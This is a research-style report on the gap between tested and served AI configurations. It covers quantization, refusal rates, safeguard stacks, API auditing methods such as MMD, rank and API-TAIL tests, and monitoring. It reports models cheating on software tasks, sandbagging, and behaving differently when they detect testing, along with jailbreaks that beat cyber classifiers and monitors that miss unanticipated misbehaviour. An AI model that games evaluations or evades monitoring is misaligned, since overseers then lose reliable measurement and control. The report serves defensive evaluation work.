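It is hard to know whether the test was the strongest. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as only a lower bound, as it did with o1. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that kept the model's reasoning added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort, which shows how much an evaluator could miss.

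The token budget also limits what a test shows. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks, it allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. According to OpenAI's card, performance was still rising at both limits, so a user who paid for more tokens might get better results. The number of attempts matters too. GPT-5.5 completed one of the simulated networks, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. That one success shows that the model can do it, but ten failures would still have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

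Models can also distort the measurement. Evaluators worry that a model will deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging, but a model can also cheat to do well. METR (2026) couldn't settle on a firm result for GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, because the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. This happened even though OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on its standard harness.

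Outside evaluators with good access still need to trust the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of questions about GPT-5 that OpenAI answered. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, so part of the evidence for METR's evaluation came from OpenAI.

### "The model tends to refuse"

Testing the strongest setup doesn't establish a worst case for refusals, because changing the configuration can raise or lower refusal rates, and nobody can reliably predict which served configuration will refuse least. Testing a version with its refusals removed does give a worst case, but a developer who relies on it has to assume that the model refuses nothing, and so can't count trained refusals as a protection.

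Earlier sections described quantized copies that lost 12 to 68 points of their refusal rate while their quality held up, and a model whose vulnerability to jailbreaks moved by 8.9 points when only the engine changed. These figures come from small open-weight models and don't transfer to the largest systems, but they show that a refusal rate needs to be measured again in each configuration that serves users, at least until somebody shows that it doesn't change. Kadadekar, whose batching experiments found only small effects, also argues that safety work should cover the deployment configuration.

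Tests of behaviour can also be unreliable when a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, found clear signs of this awareness in GPT-5.5's written reasoning in 22.1 per cent of samples, compared with 17.3 per cent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the result will be too favourable, and repeating the test won't correct it.

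One remedy is to make tests look like real work. OpenAI tested its coding agents by taking recordings of its own staff's sessions, letting GPT-5.5 continue from a point partway through, and simulating the responses of any outside tools. It then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to pick out the genuine recording from each pair of real and simulated sessions. The judge was right 52.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In the simulated sessions, 0.01 per cent of GPT-5.5's final turns showed serious misbehaviour, the same rate as for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the highest severity level never occurred.

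That is probably as close as a test before release can get to one kind of use. But the sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI treats the results as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

### "The safeguards hold"

A test of classifiers, monitors and account bans applies to the combination that the testers attacked, and a small change to one part can alter the result. GPT-5.5, for example, has a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model examines the answer and blocks it if it is too dangerous. If the classifier sends 95 per cent of dangerous answers to the slower model, and that model blocks 90 per cent of them, together they stop 85.5 per cent. If an engineer then installs a cheaper classifier that sends only 80 per cent, the total falls to 72 per cent, although the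 slower model has not changed.

AISI's 2026 test of these safeguards came close to checking the final combination. In six hours, its experts developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but AISI couldn't verify whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured. Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the serious ones they had verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks and doesn't replace the check that AISI couldn't complete.

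In an account of its work with government institutes, OpenAI writes that it gave AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards and model versions without certain guardrails, and switched off some protections during the tests. An attack that works when account bans are off might fail in the real service, where the attacker could be banned before succeeding. A prototype safeguard may also be stronger or weaker than the released version.

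For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI ran its evaluations on the base model without system-level safeguards, so the results have the same limit as those of the joint exercise with Anthropic.

Verified security professionals get more permissive access to GPT-5.5, as they do with Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's enforcement rules also vary between products. Any claim that the safeguards hold therefore has to specify the product and the class of user. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards from earlier deployments, often with little new testing. That saves effort when the new model resembles the old one, but the earlier tests may be out of date if the new model writes harmful answers in a form the old classifier wasn't built to recognize.

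### Arguments that the gap matters little

Changes that make a model cheaper to serve usually make it less capable, so a developer might expect a test of the full-quality model to overstate the danger of the served one. OpenAI's framework makes a similar assumption. If a model hasn't crossed the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability, quantized, distilled or fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a large gain in capability.

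For quantization, this seems a sound rule about capability, but it only usually holds. In the comparison by Pape and colleagues, the DeepSeek model solved 20.57 per cent of programming problems with the reference engine and did better on four of the five serving engines, reaching 25.14 per cent on vLLM. The gap is probably about eight problems, so chance could explain much of it, but a faster engine doesn't have to lower scores. The rule also doesn't cover refusals. A four-bit copy can be only slightly less capable and still refuse much less often, and for a model above the threshold, that removes one of the protections the developer relied on.

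In capability tests, differences between configurations are often small compared with the other uncertainties. GPT-5.5 scored 90.5 per cent, plus or minus 12.9 points, on AISI's hardest short hacking tasks. Pape and colleagues found a median gap of 3.3 points between engines. If the two errors are independent, they combine as √(12.9² + 3.3²) ≈ 13.3 points, so the difference between engines adds only about 0.4 points.

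However, running more trials shrinks only the first kind of error. In the example with the bad path, 30,000 trials on the main configuration would measure its failure rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but users would still face an overall rate of 2.9 per cent. The typical gap is also a poor guide to the rare large one. Most quantized files changed refusals little, but a provider that happened to pick one of the bad files could have lost most refusals.

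Finally, a developer can argue that monitoring will catch whatever the tests miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection from training to deployment, including monitoring and safeguards that block answers. Monitoring has a great advantage over testing because it observes the served system itself, so nobody has to argue that the results carry over. It also covers far more requests than any test. If a service gets 100,000 harmful requests a day and its failure rate rises from 1 to 2.9 per cent, it fails 1,900 more times a day, and even a mediocre monitor should detect the change.

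But a monitor has to recognize the failures. OpenAI tested its monitor for internal coding agents on 21 recordings that staff had rated as serious, and it flagged them 97.6 per cent of the time. On 63 borderline cases, the rate was 69 per cent. OpenAI also removed known types of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to imitate unanticipated ones. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, the level that people mainly review. It rated most of the rest one level lower, where OpenAI is adding steps to pick out unusual cases.

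A monitor can also stop being useful when the configuration changes. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* found that some warning signs of a wrong answer, which take little compute to check, work for reasoning models on servers but fail for a model on users' devices. That model's stated confidence was so uniformly high that it couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Monitoring also uses extra computing, and Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring for Astra at about 20 per cent. A developer can't monitor an open-weight model that runs on other companies' servers. OpenAI's framework concentrates on harms that are immediate or irreversible, and to prevent these a monitor has to block the answer before the user receives it.

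## Checking from outside what an API is serving

A company that buys access to an open-weight model usually sees only the text that comes back. Asking the model for its name failed to reveal its size, version or quantization in earlier research cited by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. But the customer can download the same weights, run them in a trusted reference configuration and compare the answers with the API's.

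### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same output distribution. In its basic form, an auditor does the following:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues took 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. Send each prompt to the API ten times at temperature 1, and run it ten times on the reference weights.
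3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average the counts and calculate D = (two reference answers) + (two API answers) − 2 × (one of each).
5. Mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. Repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

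Suppose two reference answers match in six positions on average. If the API samples from the same distribution, two API answers also match in about six positions, as do an API answer and a reference answer, so D is about 6 + 6 − (2 × 6) = 0. If the API runs at a lower temperature, its answers resemble each other more. If two API answers then match in 14 positions on average, and an API answer and a reference answer match in seven, D is 6 + 14 − (2 × 7) = 6. Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

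Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by quantizing them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time, but it was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the model was trained on code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia.

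"Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports tests, run in the summer of 2024, of 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Providers could use either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Three of the 11 passed with the Wikipedia prompts and failed only with programming tasks or general instructions, so the choice of prompts affects the result. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider received the results before publication.

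### Ranking each answer

The MMD test sends every prompt to the API several times. Zhu and colleagues send each prompt once and do the repeated sampling on their own machine, where it costs less.

An auditor scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under a reference model. At every position, the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the actual token's rank. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks, so a higher score means less likely tokens. For example, a four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 20 scores about 1.02.

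The auditor then runs the same prompt 100 times on the reference model and scores those answers too. If 62 of them score lower than the API's answer, the API's answer has a rank of 0.62, with ties broken at random. When the API and the reference have the same distribution, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers, so over 100 prompts about ten ranks should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A different model would tend to choose words that are unlikely under the reference model, which pushes the ranks towards 1, and a lower temperature pushes them towards 0. A standard test, Cramér–von Mises, measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

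To imitate a provider that alters only some of its traffic, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test no better than chance at detecting the altered answers would still score 0.05, because it raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

| Alteration | Average detection rate of the rank test |
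|---|---|
| Four-bit weights | 0.64 (Llama), 0.59 (Mistral), 0.39 (Gemma) |
| Eight-bit weights | 0.13 (Llama), 0.05 (Mistral), 0.05 (Gemma) |
| Hidden system prompt that encourages harmful answers | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The test could not detect eight-bit weights in two of the three models. It detected the hidden prompts very well, even though the auditor's questions came from ordinary conversations.

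The rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B served by the commercial providers Nebius and Novita in at least 96 per cent of trials. It flagged the same models on a different Nvidia chip in 6 to 9 per cent, close to the expected false alarm rate. MMD flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19 per cent. Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left, so a position-by-position comparison found hardly any matches. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21 per cent of trials.

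### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests compare the API with one or two reference configurations. But honest providers choose their own temperature defaults, cut-offs, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these settings as legitimate and looks only for a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model.

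One method assumes that an unusual setting makes every answer slightly more or less surprising, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The auditor sends 200 prompts, once each, and uses the advertised weights to compute how likely each returned token was. An answer's score is its total surprise minus the total expected under the advertised model, divided by the standard deviation, so a typical answer scores about 0.

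The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so the program tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the average of the 200 scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores were normally distributed, about one in 740 answers from an honest provider would score that high. To set a realistic limit, the auditor generates answers in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the program finds the count that an honest audit exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, and the highest of these counts becomes the limit. The limits were five to eight answers in 200, so penalties and other settings make such high scores far more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

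Mei and colleagues measured false alarms at 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The highest rate at any endpoint was 6.9 per cent. They relied on the providers' statements and a short check that the temperature setting worked, but nobody confirmed which model was running. If one of the 26 had been quietly replacing a few answers, its clean result would be a missed detection.

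The researchers had no known case of cheating to test the audit on, so they built mixtures by taking about 10 per cent of the answers from another model's API and generating the rest from the advertised weights. The table shows how often a 200-request audit detected the mixture. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and the provider's default settings.

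| Advertised model | Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
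| | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model is the hardest substitute to detect. With long answers from the model developer's platform, the detection rate was at most 7 per cent, even when the previous release produced a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. A provider that never upgraded a few of its servers could therefore pass the audit, and a safety test of the new release would not cover the answers from those servers.

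Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD and rank tests themselves to allow for the same honest settings, and neither then detected a 10 per cent substitution with short answers. They gave MMD only two answers per prompt, but it also failed in a separate check with ten.

The list of legitimate configurations includes some with four-bit weights, and the test flagged the three endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B at four bits in at most 0.3 per cent of audits. But four-bit copies of some small models have refused much less often than the originals, so an auditor who cares about refusals might want to know about a switch to four-bit weights, which this test is designed to ignore.

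### Moonshot's checks on its own models

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, checks providers with fixed tasks. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes a tool for customers choosing a provider on performance as well as price and speed. The tool then focused on tool calls. With the release of Kimi K2.6, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks, and gave the scores of Moonshot's own API on three of them.

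| Check | What it is for | Moonshot's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Does the API enforce the required settings, such as temperature and top-p? A provider must pass this before the rest | |
| OCRBench | A five-minute test of image input | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization damage that appear only in long answers | 98.4 |
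| K2VV ToolCall | Does the model call tools at the right time and in the right format? | |
| SWE-Bench | A complete programming task with an agent; Moonshot has not published this one | |

Moonshot built the verifier after users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. Many of these scores came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot says it will publish a leaderboard of providers, and it gives them early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do. It also sells its own API, which is the standard for judging other providers.

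The tool-call check replays the same conversations through a provider and through Moonshot's API and compares the decisions to call a tool. Suppose both call a tool on 450 requests, the provider makes 50 extra calls, and it misses 100 that Moonshot's API made. Then

precision = 450 / (450 + 50) = 90%

recall = 450 / (450 + 100) ≈ 81.8%

F1 = 2 × 450 / (2 × 450 + 50 + 100) ≈ 85.7%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it leaves out requests on which neither the provider nor Moonshot's API called a tool. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents a version of the test with 2,000 conversations, gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark. If the provider and Moonshot's API each called a tool on 550 requests, the provider could pass even if the two differed on whether to call one in nearly 300 requests. The mark is probably low because a model sampled at temperature 1.0 doesn't always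 give the same output for the same request.

F1 also doesn't measure whether the calls work. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running an earlier version of the check on the vLLM engine with a Kimi K2 model and about 4,000 requests.

| | Moonshot's API | vLLM at first | vLLM after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
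| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The engineer traced the failures to three faults. vLLM dropped the instruction that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text. It turned empty messages into a piece of code that ended up in the prompt. It also threw away some usable calls because their labels had a slightly different format. The text of the post gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, but its table gives 1,007.

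After the fixes, F1 was 83.57 per cent, close to the worked example, but 24 per cent of the calls were still invalid. The model sometimes called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this with software that limits the model to the tools in the request, and vLLM had no equivalent.

### What the tests can't see

| Method | Requests to the API | Length of answers | What the auditor needs |
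|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 200 to 250 | 50 to 250 tokens | Reference answers |
| Rank test | 100 | 30 tokens | Weights, and 10,000 reference answers |
| API-TAIL | 200 | 30 to 400 tokens | Weights, and honest answers for setting the limit |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Whole benchmarks | Up to 98,304 tokens | The developer's own results |

The statistical tests all use short answers, so they can't detect an output limit that cuts off long reasoning or a context window smaller than advertised. These were among the most common faults when Epoch AI compared providers. Moonshot's maths check would catch a low output limit, but it applies only to Moonshot's models.

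Closed models are harder to check because there are no public weights to compare with. MMD needs only samples, so an auditor can save a model's answers and compare them with new ones months later. This can reveal whether the model has changed since the first samples were taken, but not whether the API matched the tested version at that time. These tests also wouldn't easily find a rare fault. When Anthropic first began misrouting Sonnet 4 requests, the error affected 0.8 per cent of them, which would be one or two requests in a 200-request audit.

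A cheating provider can also try to recognize the audit and answer it with the real model. Ten copies of the same odd request are easy to spot, especially for a provider that already caches prompts. Zhu and colleagues chose natural prompts and single requests to avoid this, but they haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. The verifier's questions are even easier to recognize, since anyone can download most of them.

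An auditor could run a stricter check if the provider disclosed its sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The auditor could then repeat those choices on the reference model and compare the answers token by token, with some allowance for rounding. According to *DiFR* (2025), MMD and the rank test don't use a shared seed, so they show only that answers fit the reference distribution.

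Even reliably detecting a difference tells an auditor little about safety. Gao and colleagues compared MMD distances with differences in programming scores and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). One reason is that two configurations can produce very different text but get equal scores because both fail nearly every task. None of these audits measured refusal rates. They could flag a hidden system prompt that made a model more cautious just as they would flag one that made it reckless.

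An API that passes these tests may still differ from the reference, because the tests are designed to detect a difference and don't establish equivalence within a margin. To compare refusals, an auditor has to send harmful requests to both the API and the reference. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) method can make this comparison if the auditor records each answer as "refused" or "complied" instead of as tokens. The test would then detect only a difference in the refusal rate.

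### When a difference isn't dishonesty

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as Llama 3 8B differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The printed examples suggest that the cause may have been sampling settings rather than different weights. Given a broken-off book reference three times, Meta's weights continued it in different ways, while Perplexity's endpoint named the same publisher and year every time. A lower temperature or a tighter top-p cut-off would produce such repetition with the original weights. Gao and colleagues had asked every provider for temperature 1, but a provider can ignore that setting. Six of the 36 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classified appeared to ignore it.

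The researchers also found that their test could wrongly flag a model's own developer. The developer's endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B penalizes repeated tokens. When the researchers reran the test with such penalties left off the list of legitimate configurations, it flagged that endpoint in 26.9 per cent of audits with short answers. Repeating the audit would not have cleared the developer, since the penalty applied every time.

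When cheating is rare, many of the providers flagged by even a well-calibrated test will be honest. Suppose five of 100 providers cheat, and an audit catches 69 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag three or four cheating providers and about five honest ones.

Ordinary engineering faults are also common. The vLLM engineer's first run lost more than 80 per cent of the expected tool calls, though the engineer was not trying to save money. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, an account of serving Kimi K2.5, warns that overloaded servers can report success when they have turned a request away. As a provider, Fireworks has an interest in this explanation, but Li and colleagues found the same kind of false success in their routing logs.

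Mei and colleagues cite research that documents deceptive claims about models by commercial gateways. But for a customer, a provider's motive may matter less than whether it discloses changes to the model. Only two of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues audited disclosed any optimization that changes a model's answers. Customers who are told that a provider quantizes a model to save money can decide whether to test refusals again, while those who aren't told are left relying on someone else's safety test, even if the provider didn't mean to mislead them.

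## What testing the deployed system would require

A company that serves its own model knows things that an outside auditor has to guess. It can list the configurations it runs, log which one answered a request and repeat a test on each of them. To claim that a safety result holds for its customers, it would need to do roughly the following:

1. List every serving path and its share of the traffic.
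2. Fix the equivalence margin for each safety property.
3. Run the full safety suite on one reference configuration.
4. Run a short suite with the same prompts on every other path, through the public endpoint, with the default prompts and safeguards on.
5. Write down which changes call for a new test.
6. Keep testing in production.
7. Record the engine, precision and version with every result.

### Paths, traffic and the margin

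Suppose a developer serves one model on three types of chip, at two precisions, with three effort settings, in four products, and uses separate server pools for short and long contexts. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 144 combinations, before counting engine versions or sampling settings. Some won't exist, for instance because one product offers only one effort setting. The developer can use its request logs to find which combinations exist and how much traffic each gets.

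The traffic shares also show how much the developer can leave untested. If untested paths handle a share u of the harmful requests, and the tested paths fail at most 1 per cent of the time, the worst case for the whole service is

F = (1 − u) × 1% + u × 100%

If the untested share of traffic, u, is 5 per cent, the upper limit on the failure rate, F, is 5.95 per cent. To guarantee a failure rate below 3 per cent, the developer can leave only about 2 per cent of traffic untested. These figures assume that untested paths fail every time, which is unlikely, but the developer has no evidence for a lower limit.

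One way to choose the margin is to decide how many extra harmful answers would be tolerable. If a path receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and the company would tolerate 100 extra harmful answers, the margin is one percentage point. For a path with 1,000 requests, the same tolerance gives a margin of ten points. That may be acceptable for harm that users run into by accident, but it is far too loose for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the path. The most dangerous requests therefore need the same narrow margin on every path.

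### The reference and the short suite

The full suite includes red teaming, long agent tasks and tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer can realistically run all of it on only one or two configurations. The best reference for refusals is probably the configuration that handles the most user traffic, with its usual system prompt and safeguards. A laboratory set-up is easier to repeat, but if no customer uses it, every claim about the service depends on a comparison between the laboratory set-up and the one customers use. Dangerous capabilities still need a separate test with the strongest set-up.

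Each of the other paths gets a shorter suite. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting the service uses and adding ordinary questions as controls. If the ordinary answers change as often as the refusals, the path's fault isn't specific to safety. The suite also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, since a path that refuses both more often hasn't become better at recognizing harm. Kadadekar also advises reporting rare changes in one direction separately from the average. His test of mixed batches could not rule out a small shift in the average, even with 14,250 records.

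Running the suite through the public endpoint applies the provider's defaults and safeguards, but the testing software may change them. The UK's AISI develops Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. *Model Providers*, a page in Inspect's documentation, describes several behaviours that could distort a refusal test.

| What happens | Effect on a refusal test |
|---|---|
| Inspect turns off Google's adjustable content filters unless the tester sets them | The result describes Gemini without filters that an app may keep on |
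| Anthropic's API rejects temperature and top-p from the version dated 21 October 2026, so Inspect doesn't send them | Nobody can repeat an older run at temperature 0 through that version |
| DeepSeek has answered requests for its retired V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash since 10 September 2026 | A result filed under the old name describes the newer model |
| Anthropic's own API can pass a request that its classifiers declined to another Claude model, if the customer asks for this; the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can't | The same request may end in a refusal on one route and an answer on another |
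| Meta restricts a customer's key after repeated policy violations, and every streamed request then gets a refusal | The harmful prompts could trigger the restriction, and the model would appear to refuse perfectly |

Harmless control prompts would expose the last problem, because the restricted key would get refusals for those too. The first problem is harder to notice. Turning the filters off is a sensible default when testing what a model can do, but a tester who wanted to know what customers get would see nothing in the scores to show that the filters were off.

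### How many prompts each path needs

Suppose the reference refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, and the developer wants to know whether another path refuses only 97 per cent. For two separate sets of prompts, the standard formula is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The value z_α is 1.96 for a test at the 5 per cent level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So

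n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

Each configuration needs about 765 prompts, or about 110,000 for all 144. If all the configurations behaved identically, 143 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level would still produce about seven false alarms. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold among the comparisons removes most of those but requires about 1,900 prompts per configuration, or 274,000 in all. Testing separately for each of ten kinds of harm would require 2.7 million.

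Running the same prompts on both configurations can reduce the number of prompts needed. If every prompt that fails on the reference configuration also fails on the other, about 390 prompts are enough. If failures on the two configurations are unrelated, the test needs about 770, the same number as if each configuration were tested on different prompts.

These numbers are for detecting a difference. To show that two configurations are equivalent, the developer needs a number that depends on the margin m and on d, the share of prompts whose marks change in either direction. If the two are in fact equally good, a paired equivalence test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power needs roughly

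n = 8.56 × d / m²

| Share of marks that change | Prompts for a margin of 2 points | Prompts for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 430 | 1,710 |
| 4% | 860 | 3,430 |
| 10% | 2,140 | 8,560 |
| 17.7% | 3,780 | 15,120 |

The last row uses the share that Singh measured between two four-bit versions of a Qwen model on GSM8K, a school maths test. GSM8K has only about a third of the questions that a two-point margin requires, and GPQA Diamond has too few for any row of the table. Too few questions is a large part of the reason that most of the published comparisons in Singh's audit showed neither a difference nor equivalence. Refusal tests on a model that almost always refuses need fewer questions, because few marks can change.

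The developer can also test fewer combinations. Software engineers often test every pair of settings rather than every combination. Twelve well-chosen configurations out of the 144 are enough to pair each chip with each product, each precision with each effort setting, and so on. At 765 prompts each, that is about 9,200 prompts. Such a test can reveal a fault that depends on one or two settings but may miss one that depends on three. It also covers only the settings that somebody thought to list. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size isn't among the five settings in the example.

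### New tests after changes

A developer who decides after each change whether it is big enough to test will be tempted to skip the test. Listing in advance the kinds of change that require testing avoids this.

| Change | Test before it reaches all users |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a late checkpoint | Full suite on the reference |
| Lower precision, or a newly converted file | Paired suite on every path that loads the file |
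| New engine version, compiler or kernel | Paired suite, with ordinary questions as controls |
| Default effort, sampling or handling of long conversations | Paired suite in each affected product, including resumed sessions |
| System prompt or tools | Paired suite in that product, for each model it offers |
| Classifiers, monitors or account rules | Attacks on the combined safeguards, plus harmless requests |
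| Routing or load balancing | Check of the traffic shares, and a paired suite on any path that grows past the untested limit |

A list can't cover changes that nobody intended, such as requests going to the wrong servers. To catch those, the developer needs a small test that runs all the time. Suppose it sends 100 harmful prompts a day through each serving path. If a path's refusal rate falls from 99 to 80 per cent, the developer will see about 20 failures on the first day instead of the expected one. A fall from 99 to 97 per cent would take a week or more to confirm.

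To trace an alarm to its cause, the developer needs a log that records, for every answer, the exact weights file, the engine and its version, the precision, the chip, the effort setting, the sampling values (including defaults the request didn't set), the versions of the system prompt and safeguards, the route and the date. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the score for every question as well as the average, so that others can run paired tests. They also want providers to include in each response a system fingerprint, which is a code that changes whenever the software behind the endpoint changes. A customer who saw a new fingerprint would know that an old test result might no longer apply.

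### What companies and researchers have proposed

Anthropic has publicly promised parts of this procedure. Before the faults of 2025, its engineers ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small "canary" groups first. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It had also developed evaluations that better distinguished working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release. The account gives no margin for the company's "strict equivalence standards", so a reader can't tell how strict they are.

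A continuous test that runs through the API can't find faults in the software in front of it, such as those in Claude Code seven months later, so each product needs its own test.

Anthropic then made a second set of promises, for Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt and continue removing lines one at a time to measure their effect. Changes that might make the model less capable will also have a soak period, running for a while before going further, and a gradual rollout. More staff will use the same version as the public. Anthropic also tested its automated code review on the bug that deleted reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

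These measures are close to steps 4 to 6, and few companies have described theirs in as much detail. But both accounts are about quality. Neither includes a promise to repeat refusal tests after a change in the serving stack or to publish the results, though Anthropic may do some of this privately. Customers complain when a model gets worse at coding, but few complain when it refuses less, since the users who benefit have no reason to report it. So user feedback, which helped Anthropic find its faults, is a poor substitute for a refusal test.

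A soak period also has to be long enough to collect enough of the rarest requests. If a service gets 20 requests a day about biological weapons and a new version handles 5 per cent of the traffic, the new version receives one such request a day and would take about two years to collect 765. The developer has to send its own test prompts for such requests.

Pape and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany propose rules for researchers and leaderboards, including reporting the configuration tested. They also suggest that leaderboards test models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine where feasible, and publish the difference. This would give readers a rough idea of how much a model's score depends on the engine. However, most of the rules concern reporting, so a researcher can follow them fully while testing a configuration that no customer uses.

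### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet those duties. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about five to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

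The chapter defines the "model" a developer has to consider as all versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A four-bit copy that answers most of a company's requests would seem to belong to the last group. But the chapter's examples of versions differ in fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, and it never mentions precision, the engine or the hosting company as something to test.

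It is more specific about scaffolds. Evaluators have to match the scaffolding and tools that the developer expects the model to be used with, and also match what a capable attacker could get out of the model. The provision that comes closest to covering the rest of the configuration is a recital, a statement of principle that precedes the commitments. It asks developers to take account of other software and of "the computing resources available at inference time", because these can affect how well safeguards work. Developers also have to show that test results are a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere, which they can do by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from real use. A developer who did this thoroughly would have to describe how the served configuration differs from the reference one.

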